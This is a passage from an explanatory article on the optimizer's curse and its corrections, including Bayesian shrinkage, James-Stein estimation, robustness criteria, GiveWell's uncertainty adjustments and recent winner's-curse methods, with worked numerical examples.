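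Regression to the mean applies to any extreme estimate, whether or not anyone chose it. Suppose the executive's analysts value one investment, which she named in advance, at $12 million. She should still lower her forecast to $7.5 million. If they value it at $2 million, she should raise her forecast to about $3.9 million. Over many such studies the analysts' errors average zero, so there is no optimizer's curse, but high estimates still tend to lead to disappointment and low ones to pleasant surprises.

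The curse, on the other hand, requires a choice but no population. The three investments from the previous section that are worth exactly $1 million, $5 million and $9 million were not drawn from a population, and their values stay the same however often the analysts repeat their study. The chosen investment still falls short of its estimate by about $2.2 million on average. The proof of the curse covers this case because it treats the true values as fixed. The correction does need a population, because it is calculated from the population's m and τ.

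### Rasmusen's cautious managers

Rasmusen used regression to defend managers whom critics considered too timid. Robert Hayes and David Garvin had complained in the Harvard Business Review in 1982 that companies demanded pretax returns of 30% or more from new projects when their existing business earned less than 20%. Other economists attributed this to irrationality or to conflicts of interest between managers and owners. Rasmusen showed that a rational, loyal manager who is indifferent to risk would also turn down projects that look better than what the firm already has.

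In the model, a boss knows what the firm's current policy earns, S, and staff provide an unbiased but noisy estimate of a new one. The boss should adopt the new policy only if its posterior mean is at least S. With normal distributions, this means that the estimate must reach

S + (σ²/τ²)(S − m)

where m is now the average value of new policies. If the current policy earns 100, new ones average 90, and both standard deviations are 15, the new policy has to look as if it will earn 110. One with an estimate of 105 would really earn 97.5 on average. The required estimate is only 101 if the staff's errors have a standard deviation of 5, but it rises to 171 if they have a standard deviation of 40.

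The extra margin exists because S is higher than m. Rasmusen expects this to be true of the average firm because it chose its current policy as the best of several. More successful firms should therefore be harder to convince, since a random new idea is less likely to improve on what they do. The same rule applies whether the boss is considering a single proposal or the best of 200, for the reason Senn's simulation illustrates.

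Risk aversion would also make a boss hesitate, but Rasmusen thinks it explains less. It would produce the same required estimate of 110 in a comparable case only if the boss disliked risk about four times as much as the historical returns on American shares imply. If the true values of new policies vary more, the boss has less reason for caution because of regression, but more because of risk aversion.

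The evidence from real companies is weaker than the theory. Rasmusen cites Stephen Pruitt and Lawrence Gitman's survey of financial officers at Fortune 500 firms, in which 80% thought that revenue forecasts for proposed projects were too high. Of all the respondents, 37% thought the overstatement was intentional and 36% attributed it to inexperience. These answers are consistent with bosses discounting the forecasts they receive, but the bosses may be right that their staff exaggerate. Rasmusen argues that a boss need not understand regression to correct for it. A boss who keeps raising the standard for approving projects until the adopted ones turn out well will end up with roughly the right standard.

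Even under a perfectly rational boss, adopted projects will earn less on average than the staff estimated, for the reason Brown gave. An auditor who wants to know whether a firm suffers from the optimizer's curse must therefore compare results with the forecast the boss relied on, which may never have been written down. A firm will also reject good projects if the staff shrink their estimates and the boss, unaware of this, shrinks them again.

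Whether Bayes' rule lowers a high estimate depends on the shapes of the distributions, as Rasmusen shows with counterexamples. Suppose new policies are equally likely to be worth anything from 93 to 103, and the staff's errors are equally likely to be anything from −2 to +2. An estimate of 100 could come from any true value between 98 and 102, all equally likely, so it needs no correction. An estimate of 104 could come only from a true value between 102 and 103, so the posterior mean is 102.5. With a lopsided prior, the posterior mean can even be higher than an above-average estimate. Posterior means still cause no expected disappointment, because the proof holds for distributions of any shape.

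### An average over the prior

After shrinkage, the expected disappointment is zero when averaged over all the sets of true values that the prior allows, but it may not be zero for a particular set. Suppose three options all have true values equal to the prior mean, and σ and τ are both 1, so that α is 0.5. The highest estimate will be 0.85 above the prior mean on average, as in the earlier example with three equal options. Shrinkage halves that gap, but the chosen option is worth only the prior mean, so an average disappointment of 0.42 remains.

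Other sets of true values offset this disappointment. If one option is worth 3 more than the prior mean and the other two are worth exactly the prior mean, the decision maker will nearly always pick the best one and forecast about 1.5. She will then be pleasantly surprised by about 1.4 on average. Such sets are rarer than those in which the options are close together, but the surprises are larger, and the surprises and disappointments balance over the whole prior.

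*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises the puzzle of how choosing the highest posterior mean can remove the expected disappointment when the prior is very wide. In that case α is close to one, and the posterior means are almost identical to the raw estimates. If the true values were in fact that widely scattered, the options would usually be too far apart for errors to change their order, so even choosing the highest raw estimate would lead to almost no expected disappointment. The guarantee fails if the prior is wide only because the decision maker knows little, while the options' true values are close together. She then barely shrinks her estimates and suffers nearly the full curse.

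## Where does the prior come from, and what happens when it is wrong?

So far we have assumed that the executive knows her prior mean, her prior standard deviation and the size of her analysts' errors. In practice she has to estimate all three. In a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler write that a proper adjustment requires understanding "the degree of uncertainty in these estimates and in the true values".

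### An uncertain prior mean

Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model, in which the prior mean is itself uncertain and has its own prior. The executive may believe that investments of this sort average about $5 million, but think she could easily be wrong about that average by $2 million. Her analysts' ten estimates are then evidence about the average as well as about the individual investments. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that each estimate now shrinks toward a blend of her original guess and the average of all the estimates.

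If ω is the standard deviation of her uncertainty about the prior mean, the average of the estimates gets this weight in the blend:

ω²/(ω² + (τ² + σ²)/n)

With ω = 2, τ = 3, σ = 4 and ten investments, the weight is 4/(4 + 2.5), or about 0.62. If the ten estimates average $8 million, the blended mean is about $6.8 million. The $12 million estimate then shrinks to $8.7 million, compared with $7.5 million when she was sure of her guess. The blended mean gets closer to the average of the estimates if she is less sure of her guess or her analysts examine more investments.

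That average is a good guide only if the errors tend to cancel. If the analysts are too optimistic about everything, the average is too high, and shrinking the estimates toward it does not remove the shared optimism.

### James-Stein estimation

The hierarchical model above still takes τ as given. James-Stein estimation, named after the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein, uses the estimates to set the amount of shrinkage too. One version applies to four or more estimates with independent normal errors and the same known σ. It multiplies each estimate's deviation from the average by

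1 − (n − 3)σ²/S

where S is the sum of the squared deviations. Take five estimates of 10, 14, 18, 22 and 36, with σ = 10. Their average is 20, the deviations are −10, −6, −2, 2 and 16, and S is 400. The factor is 1 − 2 × 100/400, or 0.5, so the top estimate falls from 36 to 28. The others become 15, 17, 19 and 21. (If S is very small the factor is negative, and users normally replace it with zero.)

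The James-Stein factor is an estimate of the shrinkage weight α. Suppose the true values come from a normal prior with an unknown mean and an unknown standard deviation τ. The estimates then have a variance of τ² + σ², and α equals 1 − σ²/(τ² + σ²). The decision maker knows σ² but has to infer τ² + σ² from S. For normal draws, (n − 3)/S equals 1/(τ² + σ²) on average, so the James-Stein factor equals α on average. With three estimates, the average of 1/S is infinite, so the rule needs at least four.

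This method is called empirical Bayes. It infers the prior from the whole set of estimates, then uses that prior to correct each one. Efron, one of the statisticians who developed the approach, calls the unknown distribution of true values a "hidden prior". Morris's *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference* (1983), a review of such methods, describes the idea as "borrowing strength from the ensemble".

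Five estimates give little information about the prior, though. In the example, the usual sample variance is 400/4, or 100, exactly what we would expect from the errors alone. Subtracting σ² from it would give an estimate of zero for τ, shrink every estimate to the average and produce a forecast of 20 for the top option. The James-Stein forecast is 28. Both methods are respectable, and the gap between their forecasts gives a fair idea of how little we can learn about a population from five estimates. With hundreds of estimates, the two forecasts would be nearly the same.

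The James-Stein theorem guarantees that, whatever the true values are, the expected squared error summed over all the options is lower than for the raw estimates. If five options are truly equal, the total falls from 5σ² to 3σ². A commenter on the blog post *Stein's Paradox* notes that Efron and Morris gave a proof in 1973 that puts no prior on the true values. In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) apply rules of this type to experiments with many treatments and also report lower squared error.

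The theorem doesn't guarantee a better estimate for each option separately. If one investment really is far better than the rest, the formula pulls its estimate toward an average that represents it poorly. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an unbiased forecast for the option with the highest estimate. When the true values come from a normal population, the formula leaves 1/(n − 2) of the expected disappointment, which is a third with five options and an eighth with ten. Some remains because the factor, which equals α on average, is too large when chance has spread the estimates unusually far apart, and those are also the cases where the top estimate is most exaggerated. Replacing negative factors with zero leaves somewhat more disappointment, about 0.54σ of the original 1.16σ for five options of equal true value.

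Smith and Winkler do not seem to have made the connection to James and Stein. *The optimizer's curse* cites nothing by James, Stein or Efron, although it cites a textbook on empirical Bayes by Carlin and Louis. Later writers on selection bias gave the connection more attention, including Efron, whose 2011 paper on Tweedie's formula offers an empirical Bayes correction for the largest of many estimates.

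### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose there are three options and the true values of τ and σ are both 1, so the correct shrinkage weight is 0.5. The table shows the average results when the decision maker uses the correct prior mean but the wrong τ. Values are measured from the prior mean.

| Assumed τ | Weight | Forecast for the chosen option | Its true value | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
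| No correction | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

A prior that is too wide corrects only part of the curse, while one that is too narrow overcorrects and produces a pleasant surprise of 0.36. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that the first mistake will be more common, because people who know little tend to state wide priors. A wide prior with the right mean never makes the forecast worse than the raw estimate. Any error in the prior mean is multiplied by 1 − α in the forecast, so if the executive's guess of $5 million is $1 million too high, her forecast will be $640,000 too high.

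Here the errors are equally large, so a wrong τ changes only the forecast. With unequal errors, it can also lead to a worse choice. In the previous section, options A, B and C had estimates of $40 million, $30 million and $24 million, with error standard deviations of $20 million, $10 million and $5 million. C was the best choice under the correct τ of $10 million. An executive who assumed a τ of $20 million would choose B. If she assumed $30 million, she would choose A and forecast $30.8 million, almost twice what A is worth on average.

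A constant shrinkage weight is right when the true values and the errors are both normal, but it can fail badly if analysts occasionally blunder. Suppose the errors in the executive's studies usually have a σ of $4 million, but one study in 20 contains a mistake that raises it to $40 million. With her original prior, a $12 million estimate still shrinks to about $7.5 million. But a $25 million estimate should shrink to about $5.5 million, rather than the $12.2 million given by the constant weight, because it almost certainly reflects a blunder. If the true values have heavy tails, an extreme estimate should shrink less, because it is more likely to be a real discovery.

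### Ben-Haim's robustness alternative

Ben-Haim accepts that Smith and Winkler's method removes the curse but has one objection: "where do you get these pdf's?" The pdfs (probability density functions) here are the prior and the distribution of the errors, and applying Bayes' rule requires both.

He proposes asking how wrong the estimates could be before the result became unacceptable. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value, q, and gives each estimate an error scale, s_i, which does not have to be a standard deviation. For a single option, the robustness is

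(V_i − q)/s_i

or zero if that is negative. She picks the option with the highest robustness. An option has zero robustness if she requires it to deliver its full estimate, which is a neat way of expressing why estimates shouldn't be taken at face value.

Suppose the executive needs at least $10 million and uses the error standard deviations as scales. The robustness of A, B and C is then 1.5, 2.0 and 2.8, so she picks C, which also ranks first after the Bayesian correction. B becomes the most robust choice if she needs between $18 million and $20 million, and A if she needs more than $20 million. Ben-Haim himself points out such reversals. When her target is demanding, she tends to favor the option with the least reliable estimate, because that is the one with some chance of reaching the target.

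A Bayesian can reply that the method still needs a prior. If the errors are normal with standard deviations s_i, ranking by robustness is the same as ranking by the probability of reaching q under a flat prior. Such a prior treats values of $10 billion and $10 million as equally plausible, and it produces no shrinkage. Ben-Haim also studies when robustness can serve as a proxy for the probability of success, and the answer depends on the same unknown distributions.

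The reply doesn't make a guessed prior correct, and robustness is a reasonable criterion for someone with a minimum to meet, such as a debt to repay. But the method doesn't give a corrected forecast, which an executive needs if she has to put a figure for the chosen investment in next year's budget. If she uses the raw estimate instead, she implicitly assumes a very wide prior.

### GiveWell and the double correction

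The charity evaluator GiveWell faces this problem when it ranks programmes partly by estimated cost-effectiveness. In 2022 it held a contest for criticisms of its work, and Noah Haber, one of the winners, argued that the optimizer's curse biased GiveWell toward programmes with uncertain evidence. He recommended simulating the uncertainty in every input and ranking programmes by a low point in the resulting distribution, such as the 20th percentile. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, by another entrant, notes that the same simulations would make an explicit Bayesian adjustment possible.

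GiveWell declined to do either in December 2023. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argues mainly that the inputs are already discounted for uncertainty, so penalizing the final figures as well would correct for it twice. For example, one trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10% a year. GiveWell multiplies this by 0.13, because nobody has replicated the result and it seems implausibly large. Vitamin A supplementation gets a factor of 0.74, and seasonal malaria medication, which has much better evidence, gets almost no reduction.

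GiveWell could remove these adjustments and instead shrink the final figure toward a prior for each programme, an approach it prefers to Haber's percentile. But its staff think they have better intuitions about how much deworming could plausibly raise income than about how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. Some inputs are also judgements with no data behind them, and it isn't clear whether or how to correct a figure that is already someone's considered belief.

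GiveWell found cases where it had not followed its own policy. It had estimated how much insecticide resistance reduces the effectiveness of bed nets by averaging very noisy tests in each country, which gave a reduction of 59% for Chad and only 14% for neighbouring Nigeria. One fix it considered was to move each country's figure toward the regional average, which is essentially the hierarchical model. GiveWell also concedes that it cannot check whether factors like 0.13 are right, because it never observes the true effects.

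The blogger titotal, whose simulation of charitable interventions appeared in the previous section, agrees that a full correction on top of the 0.13 would be a mistake. But titotal is only partly persuaded by the rest, because GiveWell still seems to assess each programme in isolation, without allowing for having selected among them. If one programme remained much more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny, GiveWell would treat the two estimates as equally trustworthy. titotal approves of GiveWell's fund for top charities, which avoids most of the problem by limiting itself to programmes with extensive evidence from randomized trials.

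The proof in the previous section partly answers this worry, because it shows that GiveWell doesn't need to allow for selection or penalize the remaining uncertainty if its final figures are posterior means. But sceptical inputs don't guarantee posterior means. For example, multiplying the posterior means of several inputs gives the posterior mean of their product only if the remaining uncertainties are unrelated. The adjustments are also uncertain. If the right factor for deworming might be 0.05 or 0.3, choosing the top programmes will favour those GiveWell adjusted too leniently. GiveWell's approach probably removes a large part of the curse, but nobody can say how much.

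### Corrections that need no prior

The simplest alternative is to estimate the chosen option again. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if the executive chooses with one set of unbiased estimates and takes her forecast from a second, independent set, her expected disappointment is zero. But she must use the new figure only as a forecast. If she switches to another investment whenever the new figure is disappointing, her choice depends on the errors in the second set too.

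A fresh study costs money, and dividing the existing data instead leaves less information for the choice or the forecast. The forecast is also noisier than one that combines all the evidence, so it can be far off in a particular case even if it is right on average.

The parametric bootstrap, which Rogard and colleagues tried alongside hierarchical Bayes, estimates the disappointment by simulation. The analyst treats the estimates as the true values, adds new random errors, picks the highest result and records how far it exceeds the value assumed for that option. The analyst repeats this many times and subtracts the average excess from the original top estimate. Noisy estimates are usually further apart than the true values, so the best option is easier to identify in the simulation than it was in the real choice, and the correction tends to be too small. For two options with equal true values,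 the expected disappointment is 0.56σ, but the bootstrap removes only 0.40σ on average.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's *Inference on Winners* (2024) corrects the top estimate by accounting for the fact that it had to exceed the runner-up to be chosen. Its conditional method finds the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median result among cases where that option won. If the executive's top estimate is $12 million, the runner-up is $4 million and σ is $4 million, the corrected estimate is about $11.9 million. If the runner-up is $11 million instead, the corrected estimate falls to about $1.7 million. The method is valid whatever the true values are, but when the top two estimates are close, the corrected estimate becomes erratic and its confidence interval can be extremely wide. The paper also offers a hybrid method that limits the interval's width.

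Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) work at Meta, which runs many online experiments. Their paper, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, uses "hybrid" in a different sense. Their method keeps the prior but makes its width less critical. It multiplies a common prior variance by a factor specific to each experiment. A surprisingly large estimate raises that experiment's factor, so the model shrinks the estimate less than a fixed prior would.

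They tested the model in simulations with a wrong prior mean, then with true effects that had heavier tails than the model assumed, and then with selection that also depended on a second outcome the model left out. Ordinary shrinkage with a single common variance did best when the prior was right, but the hybrid was more robust when the prior was wrong and beat the uncorrected estimates in every setting.

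Mudd and colleagues also compared the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the uncorrected estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 for the hybrid, which was about 21% lower than the uncorrected error. The repeat experiments are also noisy, so the improvement against the true effects may be larger. However, the test doesn't measure how much disappointment remained among the winners. The uncorrected 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, compared with 91% for both corrections, so selection may not have distorted this sample much.

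Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, argue that the right correction depends on what the decision maker wants. She may want to forecast the value of the treatment she picked, to estimate the value of the truly best treatment, or just to pick well. They use seven criteria. Three apply to each of the two estimates: average bias, squared error and the reliability of confidence intervals. The seventh is the average loss from picking the wrong treatment.

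Their main simulations compare two treatments whose true means differ by 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes. They also ran versions with more treatments and with data modelled on a commercial testing platform. No method was best in every case. Cross-fitting picks a winner with one part of the data, evaluates it with another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. It did best at forecasting the chosen treatment's value without bias when the difference was 0.5 or less. For estimating the value of the truly best treatment, cross-fitting did best when the treatments were equal, and the bootstrap did best at 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.8 the uncorrected estimate was best for both purposes, because chance rarely changed which treatment was chosen.

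The raw estimates were also the best guide to which treatment to pick, because they use all the data to choose. Removing bias can even make a decision harder. If a correction makes the estimate much noisier, a company testing a new web page against its current one may be unable to tell whether the new page is better. Berman and colleagues propose a method for confidence intervals based on empirical likelihood. It achieved the intended coverage in every setting they simulated. In the same simulations, the bootstrap-type methods were sensitive to tuning, and Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey's hybrid gave wider intervals than necessary.
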